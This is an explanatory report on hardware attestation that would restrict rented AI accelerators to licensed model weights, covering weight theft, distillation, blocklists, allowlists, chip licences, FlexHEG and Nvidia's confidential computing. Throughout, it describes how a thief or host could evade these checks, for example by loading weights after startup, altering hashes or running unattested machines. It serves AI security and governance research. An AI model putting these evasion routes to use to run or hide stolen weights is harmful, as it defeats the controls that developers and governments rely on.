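# Hardware attestation that limits rented AI accelerators to licensed model weights

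## Stolen weights, rented accelerators and remote attestation

Hardware attestation of model weights is a proposed safeguard against the use of stolen AI models. Chips in overseas data centers would either prove cryptographically which model they are running or run only licensed models. The proposal draws on confidential computing, a security technology that cloud companies already sell to customers who want privacy. Nobody appears to have built a working system that uses it for this purpose.

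The proposal aims to close the rental route, which is the running of stolen weights on accelerators rented in a third country. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. For example, an intruder might copy the weights of a leading model from an American developer's servers for an organisation that cannot get enough good chips at home, perhaps because US export rules block the sale. The organisation then sets up an ordinary-looking company, here called Harbour Translation, in a third country. Harbour rents servers from a commercial data center there, uploads the weights and runs the model. The developer still has its own copy and may not know that a second one exists.

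### What the thief has and what it lacks

Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. The computer combines the user's input with the model's weights in a long series of multiplications. Today's largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

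Ordinary processors are far too slow for this work. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, carry out the same few arithmetic operations on many numbers at once, and a frontier model usually needs several of them working together. A thief can easily copy a file across a border, but accelerators are harder to obtain and run because they are physical goods from a few makers and need a building with enough power.

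*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work and warned that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses its model, but it cannot stop Harbour this way because Harbour never opened an account.

A thief would probably use the model privately, for hacking or research for example, rather than resell it to the public. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that its author describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that a state short of GPUs could not compete with the original developer on price, except perhaps with a model the developer had never released. The number of accelerators needed for private use depends on how heavily the thief intends to use the model.

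### The public record of weight theft

As of late November 2026, no leading AI laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, that few cases of weight theft are known. The report covers letters from Ro Khanna, a senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access the companies' weights, and for a description of their defences.

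The closest recent case is a smaller breach at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. In November 2026 the company disclosed that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's reading of the company's bulletins, describes the last item as incomplete model weights. Anyone can download the original weights of an open model, so the intruders probably reached versions that customers had adapted.

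In October, as David recounts, Fireworks reported no evidence that the intruders had touched customers' models. A month later, with outside investigators on the case, it reported that it had found such evidence. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may discover the theft late or never, and a developer that does discover it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The small number of publicly reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that thefts are rare.

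A second breach at Fireworks suggests that thieves can also get accelerators by hijacking them. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that on October 24 the intruders came in through a cloud provider and ran an "unauthorized workload" on Fireworks's development machines. Fireworks linked the attacks to a wider run of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. Bills that large attract attention quickly, so a thief who wants months of steady use would probably prefer to rent accelerators and pay for them.

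### Distillation leaves no stolen file

Most public complaints about Chinese firms copying American models concern distillation, which is different from stealing weights. A firm that distills a model sends it a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Researchers routinely use the technique legitimately, but the complaints are about firms that distill a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

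The main official account is a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The requests went through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which helped the firms get around regional restrictions. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

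Some of the advisory's details deserve caution. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Despite this error, the general charge of distillation is consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic have reported.

A distilled model has its own weights. Its maker computed them from text, perhaps for a model of a different size and design, so they wouldn't match the original's, and a blocklist of stolen weights wouldn't catch them. An allowlist, under which only licensed weights run, could in principle stop the model on a rented chip, but the licensing authority would first have to judge where the model's abilities came from, without a stolen file to compare it with. The agencies instead recommend that developers spot accounts with abnormal usage, subtly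 alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share intelligence across companies.

### Who can see what in a rented data center

Harbour is running the stolen model weights on accelerators it rents in a data center. Six parties have a stake in this, and under an ordinary rental contract they see very different things.

| Party | What it wants | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sole control of its weights | Its own servers, and nothing of Harbour's |
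| Thief, acting through Harbour | Steady use of the model | Everything inside its rented machines |
| Host, which owns the servers | Rent, and a name for discretion | Harbour's paperwork, payments, power draw and network traffic; also the memory of an ordinary virtual machine, if it looks |
| Chip maker | Sales | Which identity keys belong to its chips, but not what customers run on them |
| Government of the developer's country | To keep the model from an adversary | Trade and company records, with no view into the chip |
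| Honest customers of the same host | Privacy for their data and their own models | Only their own rented machines |

Besides the thief, only the host could look inside the rented machine. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), a post by Gloria Z from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones can normally read the memory of each. But a host has little reason to inspect a paying customer's memory, and even if it did, it would see only unlabeled numbers.

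Confidential computing also prevents the host from seeing the data and weights on a rented chip. Honest customers such as hospitals buy it so that the host cannot read patient records. Harbour can buy the same product, and it hides stolen weights just as effectively. Any scheme to identify Harbour's model has to get that information out of the chip without exposing a hospital's data.

### Hashes, signatures and the chip's report

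A verifier, the party that checks compliance, cannot rely on the host to say which model Harbour is running. Bursell, the head of the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, explains why in the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. A customer who wants a protected environment because he distrusts the operator cannot then accept the operator's word that he is in one. The answer has to come from the hardware, and getting it requires a few building blocks.

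A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single number in the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash. The verifier can therefore check whether Harbour's file is identical to the developer's by comparing the two hashes, without handling either set of weights. When hardware records the hash of software or data as it loads, the recorded hash is called a measurement.

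A dishonest host could send the verifier a false hash. A digital signature prevents this. The signer uses a secret key to compute a tag for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the tag was made with the secret key and that the message has not changed since. In a chip built for attestation, the secret key is stored in the silicon, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that ties the key to a genuine chip.

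The measuring and signing support a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, or alter without being detected. The chip usually encrypts everything that leaves the processor for memory and turns off the debugging tools that would let an outsider watch the program run. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, so customers don't have to rewrite their software. AMD and Intel sell processors that support confidential virtual machines, the big cloud companies rent these machines out, and Nvidia's H100 accelerator has a confidential mode with its own identity key.

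In remote attestation, the chip in Harbour's server measures what has loaded, signs the measurement and sends the report to the verifier. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to a real manufacturer and that the measurement is one it accepts.

With today's products, the report from Harbour's server could be accurate and still not show the theft. It would cover the firmware, the operating system and the program that starts up, but Harbour could start a standard inference program that many honest firms use and load the stolen weights afterwards as data. Gloria Z stresses that the measurement must cover every component that affects inference, and that a correct measurement at launch does not guarantee what happens later. Workload attestation extends remote attestation to the job itself, including which weights are loaded. Even with workload attestation, a report on one virtual machine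 does not cover a second one that the host starts beside it.

All of this depends on the chip makers. Gloria Z points out that whoever controls a manufacturer's certifying keys could produce valid-looking reports for any software, with no chip involved.

### Locking weights to chips, and chips to weights

Engineers can use attestation to protect a model in two opposite directions, and people who discuss the subject easily confuse them.

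A developer can lock its weights to chips by encrypting them so that they open only on approved hardware. In the process Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the developer sends the host an encrypted file. A TEE on the host's machine produces an attestation report, which a key-management service checks before releasing the decryption key into the TEE. The host can run the model without ever holding a readable copy. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, for models that need either of the top two of its five security levels, which cover attackers up to the most capable states. Its conditions are protection against physical attack, a key that the TEE generates and stores, and audited code that cannot leak the weights.

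Most of the parts for this lock already exist. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil run AI services on the same pattern, mainly to keep users' data private. But encryption protects only the encrypted copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference and warn that an insecure backup could defeat it. If the intruder found a readable copy in a backup or on a training cluster, Harbour needs no key to use it.

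Locking chips to weights is meant to work even after the weights have been stolen. The hardware runs only approved models, or reports which model it is running, so that a thief with a perfect, unencrypted copy has nowhere to use it. Gloria Z considers the extreme version, a chip with one model's weights fused permanently into the metal. Such a chip could run nothing else, but it would need its own manufacturing process and would be out of date as soon as the developer released a new model. She thinks the industry is unlikely to accept it and suggests the looser aim of making it impossible to run dangerous software undetected on a flexible chip.

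The looser version is still only a proposal, and it is harder to impose than encryption. A developer that encrypts its weights can withhold the model from any host that refuses attestation, but it has no such leverage over Harbour, which already has the model. The lock would have to be in chips that belong to a host whose paying customer, Harbour, wants them unlocked, and the developer has no contract with either. Encryption also burdens only the developer and the hosts it chooses, and it gives some protection on the first server that uses it. A lock on chips burdens every customer of every host that adopts it, including the hospital, and achieves little while Harbour can rent unlocked accelerators from another data center.

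## Choosing what the chip must report or refuse

The size of that burden depends on the rule the chips follow. Under the mildest rule, customers run whatever they like and the chip reports a hash of the weights it has loaded. A chip with a blocklist refuses the weights on the list, while a chip with an allowlist accepts only licensed weights. Under the strictest rule, the machine can serve only one model.

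| Rule | What has to be trustworthy | What an honest customer loses | Which thief it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the hash | The chip's signing key and the component that computes the hash | Secrecy about which well-known model it runs | Nobody directly; it exposes a thief with an exact copy, if someone acts on the report |
| Blocklist | The component that computes the hash, the component that refuses, and whoever keeps and delivers the list | Very little, unless its own model ends up on the list by mistake | A thief with an exact copy of a listed model |
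| Allowlist | The component that computes the hash, the component that refuses, and the authority that signs licences | Freedom to run a new or newly adapted model without permission | A thief with an exact or altered copy, unless it tricks the authority into licensing it |
| Single-model machine | The manufacturer | Every other use of the machine | Any thief, on that machine |

A hash is useful only to a verifier who already has a matching one, so developers would have to register the hashes of their closed models in advance. This would not expose the weights. But many reported hashes would match nothing, because many honest customers run weights that no one else has. A hospital might adapt an open model to its own records, for example. An unknown hash is therefore no sign of theft, and a thief can avoid a match by altering the stolen file even slightly. If Harbour runs an exact copy, the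 reported hash will match the registered one, but the host or a government still has to read the report and end the rental.

With a blocklist, the chip stops Harbour without waiting for anyone to act. But if developers list only the models they know to be stolen, the list misses thefts they haven't noticed. A developer could instead list each closed model as soon as training ends, so that the chips also refuse stolen copies nobody has discovered. The chips would then refuse the developer's own copy on any accelerators it rents, so it would need an exception for those machines.

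An allowlist needs the same precaution. Harbour's file is identical to the one the developer runs legitimately, so if the list held only hashes, the chip would run the stolen copy. A weight licence therefore has to name the hardware as well as the weights, and the issuer has to replace the licence whenever a host swaps out a broken accelerator.

An allowlist is useful because the chip refuses any altered copy, which has a new hash and no licence. But the chip also refuses everyone else's new models. A customer who adapts a model creates new weights, and a training run creates new weights at every step, so a chip under a strict allowlist is useless for training. The host could set aside other machines for training, but then Harbour would ask for one of those.

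Some customers also use accelerators for work that involves no AI model, such as physics simulations. A chip that checks only the weights would have to rely on the customer's statement that a job has none. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one way around this, which is to let customers reach the hardware only through a fixed set of commands. If only one command could load weights, the check could be part of that command. Customers would have to adapt their software to the command set, and the designers would have to ensure that no other command could be used to load weights.

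A blocklist that developers fill in advance would therefore work as well as an allowlist against exact copies of the weights, and it would burden other customers far less. The main reason to prefer an allowlist is that thieves might alter the weights.

### Designs written to police training

Most of the existing designs address treaties and limits on training, and cover stolen models only in passing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check that a developer had kept to such a limit. According to the summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the chip's firmware periodically saves a snapshot of the weights during training, computes its hash, and either stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.

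Inspectors later pick a sample of chips and ask the developer for its training record. The snapshots in the record have to match the hashes, and the code and data have to account for the changes from each snapshot to the next. To protect the developer's secrets, Shavit suggested that both sides run this check on a neutral computing cluster they trust. Petrie and Aarne propose making such logging less intrusive by keeping the logs on site unless an incident calls for them, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or by sending them to regulators only after a delay.

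Catching Harbour needs much less of this machinery. A limit on training concerns how a model was made, so inspectors have to follow its weights as they change. The weights stay the same during ordinary inference, so the verifier only has to compare their hash with the registered hashes. The hash has to cover only the weights, because the rest of the accelerator's memory holds the text the model is working on. That text changes constantly, so a hash of the whole memory would never match.

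Sampling works less well against a thief than against a large training run. A large training run occupies thousands of accelerators for months, while Harbour might need only two servers with eight accelerators each. Suppose a host has 10,000 accelerators and inspectors check 100 at random. They are almost certain to find a training run that uses half of the accelerators, but they have only about a 15% chance of checking any of Harbour's 16. An audit months later also does little good if Harbour has closed by then and its owners have opened another company.

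*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes a more detailed reporting scheme called "hardware-backed workload certificates". The customer starts each job by declaring whether it is training or inference, and which parts of memory or which data packets will hold the model weights, the training data and the users' data. System software, whose presence the hardware guarantees, then examines the code and the running job to check whether the declaration is true. Next, it either checks that the declared model meets the agreed rules or signs a log so that the verifier can check later.

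An operator could still hide a certificate after the chip produces it. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips keep a tamper-resistant count of their certificates, or that each certificate include the amount of computing it covers, so that the verifier can compare the total with what the chips could have done.

For stolen weights, the check against the agreed rules only requires looking up a hash. Checking the declaration remains hard, because Harbour could declare an open model while running the stolen one from another part of memory. Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem to confirm what code is running and where the model is in memory when the customer is trying to disguise both. Without a solution, a certificate proves only that the declared weights were somewhere on the machine.

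Their task was harder than this one in other ways, because they wanted to verify the conduct of a state that might have the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user all working together to deceive the inspectors. The maker of Harbour's rented chips is normally not working with the thief, so the verifier can rely on the maker's keys.

Companies have started building something close to a reporting rule. Petrie and Aarne report that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working in 2025 on credible records of how a model was trained. In EQTY's approach, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software that loads at startup, and a temporary key signs any code or data that loads afterwards. Such a record would show the stolen weights even if Harbour loaded them after startup. But the companies designed it for developers who want to prove how they trained a model, so Harbour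 would leave the signing software off unless a host or a law required it.

### From licensed chips to licensed weights

Offline licensing is a fairly simple way to make a chip refuse work. Kulp and colleagues proposed it at RAND in 2024, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work. The chip's owner obtains a signed digital licence for a certain amount of computing. A meter on the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles, and when the allowance runs out the chip slows down or stops until the owner supplies a new licence. In RAND's version, Ansari reports, a GPU without a licence falls to 1% of its normal performance.

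The chip checks the issuer's signature to rule out forgeries. Each licence names a single chip, so it will not work on another, and has a higher number than the last, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. Intel already does something similar for commercial reasons with its On Demand service, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a chip.

O'Gara and colleagues wanted to make chips less useful to anyone who steals them or diverts them to a country under export controls. Their scheme would not affect Harbour, because its host bought the accelerators legally and renews the licences on time, and the meter counts the stolen model's operations the same way as any other model's. To stop Harbour, the issuer would have to add the hash of an approved model to the licence, and the chip would have to compute the hash of the loaded weights before it unlocked. That would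 turn the chip licence into a weight licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) mentions licences for specific model weights only as future work.

A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes something closer to an allowlist. Models would need a safety certificate before a GPU would load them, much as websites need a certificate from a recognised authority for visitors to trust them. The concern is that criminals could strip the safeguards from powerful open models and use them for cyberattacks. Because nobody can yet certify that a model is safe, the post suggests instead running only the version the developer originally published and refusing versions modified by others.

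That substitute would not stop Harbour, which has an unmodified original. It would also shut out honest people who adapt models, as the author admits. The author suggests limiting the rule to models above a certain level of danger, but a chip cannot determine a model's abilities from its weights, so the limit would have to depend on something cruder, such as size. The author also reports building a proof of concept on AMD's confidential virtual machines. It did not use Nvidia's software, which is closed to outsiders, so at best it demonstrates the idea on a different part of the server.

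The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each accelerator in an enclosure with a small second processor, which later papers call a guarantee processor. All traffic to and from the accelerator passes through this second processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and permanently disables the accelerator.

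FlexHEG's designers had agreements between rival governments in mind, and their main examples are limits on the size of training runs and on the data that developers may use. The rules can change only if enough authorised parties sign the update. To keep chips current, the guarantee processor could block any accelerator that goes without an update for, say, three months. That interval would suit a treaty better than a blocklist, because a newly listed model could run until the next update arrived. Petrie and Aarne suggest that small changes within agreed limits could need fewer signatures than a change to the whole system. New blocklist entries might count as small changes.

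When FlexHEG's supporters do mention weight theft, they usually have in mind locking weights to chips. In the 2024 design, a developer encrypts a model so that only chosen guaranteed chips can decrypt it. An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP) presents this as a way to export American chips and models together, and proposes a three-year research programme of about $30 million. Harbour already has a readable copy, so encrypting the model now would not help. The guarantee processor would have to recognise unencrypted weights as they are loaded and refuse them.

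One part of the 2024 design could make an allowlist less burdensome. Each guarantee processor passes on a record of the computation behind its results, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its random starting weights. A chip could then license a newly trained model automatically, because a stolen file would lack this record. Models trained on older chips would lack it too, so their owners would still have to apply for a licence.

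Nobody appears to have built this version of FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, which may help distinguish kinds of jobs but would not identify a particular set of weights. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and put FlexHEG, off-switches and proofs of training under "requires R&D", the category for technically plausible ideas with no working prototype.

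### Where to put the check

Nvidia could add a check to its driver, the software through which programs use a GPU, more quickly than it could change a chip. The forum author favours this because new GPUs tend to need recent versions of the driver. But the driver runs on the server's main processor, where whoever controls the machine can alter or replace it. A TEE can prove that the approved software is running but, as Petrie and Aarne note, it cannot stop someone from running different software without those guarantees. A driver check may therefore be good enough for a reporting rule, if the verifier treats a missing report as a violation. A rule that makes the chip refuse unlicensed weights needs a check that the customer cannot replace.

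Firmware, the low-level code on the accelerator, is harder to replace. With secure boot, the chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and a further protection can block a return to older versions. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors, including one with full access to the chip and its memory controllers. A firmware update might therefore add a weight check that could read the weights directly, even on accelerators that hosts already own. Only Nvidia could release that update, and outsiders would struggle to confirm what the closed code does. Attackers with physical access can also defeat secure boot on some devices.

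The network card connects a server to the rest of the data center, and a company other than the accelerator's maker can supply it. Amazon already fits its own cards to Nvidia's large server racks. Modern cards move up to 100 gigabytes a second, so a two-terabyte model could pass through one in 20 seconds. If the card could hash the weights at that speed, checking them would barely delay the customer.

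However, the card can monitor only the data that passes through it, so it would miss weights that arrive on a disk. It could be set up to read the accelerator's memory directly, but in 2025 Nvidia's confidential mode blocked other companies' devices from doing so. To allow this, Nvidia would have to make an exception that did not also expose the hospital's patient records.

A separate guarantee processor right beside the accelerator can monitor more than a network card can. It can also be small, simple and open to public inspection, since it contains none of the accelerator maker's trade secrets. However, someone could intercept accelerators before the factory adds the guarantee processor, or remove the processor afterwards, so the design needs a sealed enclosure. The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip, and it makes repairs difficult.

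Speed is another difficulty. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring GPUs and 128 gigabytes with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all memory traffic would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for traffic between GPUs and 0.5% for traffic to the server. Hashing is a different calculation, but it would also take more computing power on the busier connections. Checking the weights once, as they load, avoids most of this work but cannot detect later changes.

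Circuits on the accelerator's die are the hardest to remove, because the factory makes them together with the rest of the chip. They also take the longest to deploy, since no one can add them to existing accelerators.

Ansari suggests using the activity counters on existing chips for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international ones. The counters would not help against Harbour, because they measure how much work a chip does, not which model it runs. Signed firmware seems like the better starting point. Harbour has no physical access to the machines it rents, so physical attacks on the firmware become a serious concern only if the host cooperates with Harbour.

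### The silicon cost of an off-switch

Petrie's embedded off-switch shows that a designer can add a lot of protection to a chip in very little space. An attacker could focus on a single lock, so Petrie spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right.

A block starts with an allowance of zero every time the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls. The chip therefore shuts down by default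 when licences stop coming. This is useful because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden and offline.

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which needs roughly 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, and Petrie puts the whole block at under 40,000. The cost of 10,000 blocks is then easy to work out:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

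400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5%

Converting this to area assumes that the blocks pack as tightly as the rest of the chip. It also leaves out the work of fitting thousands of extra circuits into a crowded layout, which Petrie acknowledges could complicate the design. Even so, space on the chip is clearly not the main obstacle.

But the 0.5% covers only a gate that opens when a valid licence arrives. A block that routes data left or right can confirm that a licence matches its own random number, but it handles only a tiny part of the data passing through the chip and cannot compute a model's hash. To tie the licence to particular weights, the designer would have to add a component that examines the weights and reports the result to the authority or to the blocks. All ten thousand blocks would then depend on that component, and an attacker who made it report the wrong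 weights would receive genuine licences for every block without breaking any of them.

Petrie also set out to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Having to pay for an expensive physical attack on each of those chips would be a strong deterrent. A thief who needs only 16 chips, and has a host willing to open them, could afford to spend far more on each one.

### Weights fixed in silicon

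A single-model machine could use the chips that Gloria Z considers, which have one model's weights fused into the metal. Such a chip cannot load other weights, so Harbour could rent the machine but not run its stolen file on it. The design would need no hashes, lists or licences, and it would have no check for an attacker to switch off.

The largest models would need a great deal of silicon. A trillion parameters at two bytes each come to 16 trillion bits. Even if one transistor could store each bit, the weights would take as many transistors as 200 H100s contain, not counting the circuits for arithmetic. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce that to the equivalent of 50 H100s, but would probably make the model somewhat less accurate.

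Time is a bigger problem for most hosts. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change to a chip's architecture takes about three years from design to release. Putting new weights into an existing design should be quicker, but leading developers release new models every few months, and a host would have to buy new chips each time. It could rent out the old chips only to customers who still wanted the old model. Such chips might suit a developer that expects to serve one model in enormous volume for years, but a host that serves a hospital, a film studio and a hundred start-ups needs chips that can run a different model for each.

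## Proving what machine and software are running

Hosts will therefore keep renting out general-purpose accelerators, where firmware or software has to check the weights. A verifier needs to know that this check is really in place before it can trust the result. The verifier may be on another continent from Harbour's servers, with only the chips' signatures, sent over a network, as evidence.

### From power-on to verdict

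Suppose Harbour's rented server has an Intel processor and eight Nvidia GPUs. The evidence starts with a private key that Nvidia fuses into each GPU at the factory. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host never get access to this key. Intel and AMD processors also have their own secret keys. The fused key normally certifies other keys, which sign the attestation reports.

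When the host switches the server on, the processor runs a short program from read-only memory. That program loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a measured boot, each stage is hashed before it runs, and the hardware folds the hash into a register:

new register value = hash(old register value + hash of the next stage)

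The plus sign means the two values are joined end to end. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every stage and the order in which the stages loaded. If someone substitutes a different bootloader, the final value will differ from the expected one, and nothing that loads later can correct it.

The host then starts the confidential virtual machine. The processor hashes the machine's initial memory and encrypts it with a key that no software can read. The virtual machine boots with its own kernel and drivers, which also need to be checked.

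Each GPU starts up separately and goes through secure boot, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). The hardware then blocks changes to the GPU's firmware until the next reset. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard way to create a shared secret over a line that others can watch. The GPU also supplies a signed report on its identity, firmware and settings. Customers' programs can start on the GPU only after this report passes a check.

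The GPUs are separate chips with separate keys, so the processor's report does not automatically cover them. Software in the virtual machine has to collect the GPUs' reports and bind them to the processor's. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil does this: the first program to run in the virtual machine fetches the GPU reports and appends the results to the report that the processor signs.

The verifier starts by sending a fresh random number, called a nonce, which must appear in the signed report. Without the nonce, Harbour could save a clean report, change its software and then send the saved report again. The report can also include a public key that the virtual machine has just generated, so the verifier can encrypt a reply that only this virtual machine can read.

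Next, the verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates from the signing key back to the manufacturer's root certificate, checking that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with the values it expects. Nvidia publishes the expected values for its own firmware in reference integrity manifests and runs a service that checks the evidence from the GPU and the processor together.

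Finally, the verifier checks the attestation report against its policy, which might set a minimum firmware version and forbid debugging. Nvidia's GPUs, for example, have a developer mode that keeps encryption on but lets programmers read the chip's performance counters. A strict policy would reject a GPU in that mode because the counters can leak information about the workload.

If every check passes, the verifier can confirm that genuine chips started a known virtual machine on known firmware, but not where the server is or which weights Harbour loaded after startup.

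### What the verifier can withhold

A verdict has no effect unless something depends on it. In commercial systems, this is usually the key that decrypts the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an exchange in which the developer encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second, which stays in the key-management service. The TEE sends the service its attestation report and the encrypted first key. If the report passes, the service decrypts the first key, encrypts it with the temporary public key from the report and sends it back.

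The developer also has to decide where to run the key-management service. The host's cloud is the most convenient place, but an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account there could edit the access policy and have the weights decrypted. Running the service on the developer's own machines avoids this risk, but the developer then has to build and guard it. Running it inside the TEE would meet RAND's condition on keys, but this is hard to do on some current products because their TEEs have no permanent storage.

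In September, the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for this kind of exchange. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), a developer can set conditions for decryption and withdraw access later. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration, however, uses made-up evidence in an ordinary program, and its 91 tests skip the GPU's cryptography.

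Harbour needs no key, so for the same exchange to restrict it, the verifier would have to withhold something else, such as a weight licence. The exchange could deliver a licence as easily as a key, but the accelerator would have to refuse to work without one, and no current product appears to do that.

### Support across several GPUs

Attestation of a single GPU would be little use against Harbour, which needs several. Nvidia's documents show that its Hopper-generation H100 and H200 GPUs and its newer Blackwell generation support confidential computing across several GPUs. Ansari's 2026 taxonomy, which lists this as not yet supported, is out of date for these GPUs.

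| Nvidia generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Eight GPUs in one virtual machine, in a special mode | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack, as announced | Inside the protected area, according to Nvidia |

The standard confidential mode on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs covers only one GPU. A separate mode called Protected PCIe, which Nvidia has declared generally available, places eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine. Its attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Nvidia's *580TRD1 Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* limit Protected PCIe to air-cooled servers with exactly this layout.

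Nvidia's documents were inconsistent for a while about whether confidential computing worked across multiple Blackwell GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur described an eight-GPU mode in August 2025, but the 580 driver supported confidential computing on only one Blackwell GPU at a time. In a thread on Nvidia's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer asked why the links between the GPUs disappeared in confidential mode and learned that support would come in a later release. The customer later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with the 590 driver.

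Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves the traffic between GPUs unencrypted to avoid slowing it down. A reply in another forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose this data, although the equipment to read Nvidia's proprietary links may be hard to obtain. This matters mainly to the hospital, because a verifier looking for stolen weights needs trustworthy reports from the GPUs but doesn't need the traffic between them to be secret.

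The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's product page. In October 2026 Super Protocol (2026), a vendor of confidential computing, still listed support for Rubin systems as expected rather than available, so customers may not yet be able to use rack-scale attestation. It would make Harbour's case much simpler, because Harbour's 16 accelerators are in two servers. With current eight-GPU systems, each server produces its own report, and the verifier would have to work out that the two servers are running one model between them.

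On October 21 Nvidia also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which covers a whole physical server instead of a virtual machine. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as a way for frontier developers to run their models on dedicated servers in other companies' clouds. The developer controls and checks the entire environment, and the infrastructure provider stays outside it. Super Protocol points out that the customer therefore has to build and harden the operating system and everything above it. If Harbour rented such a server, the verifier would have to judge an operating system that Harbour had built.

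Much existing hardware can't support this kind of attestation. Nvidia introduced confidential computing with Hopper, so its older GPUs lack it, and the server's processor also needs the matching Intel or AMD feature. The host has to turn confidential mode on. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* says that the company's design for containers (packaged applications) requires every GPU on the server to be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. A host that follows this design therefore can't assign a GPU to a second, unattested virtual machine.

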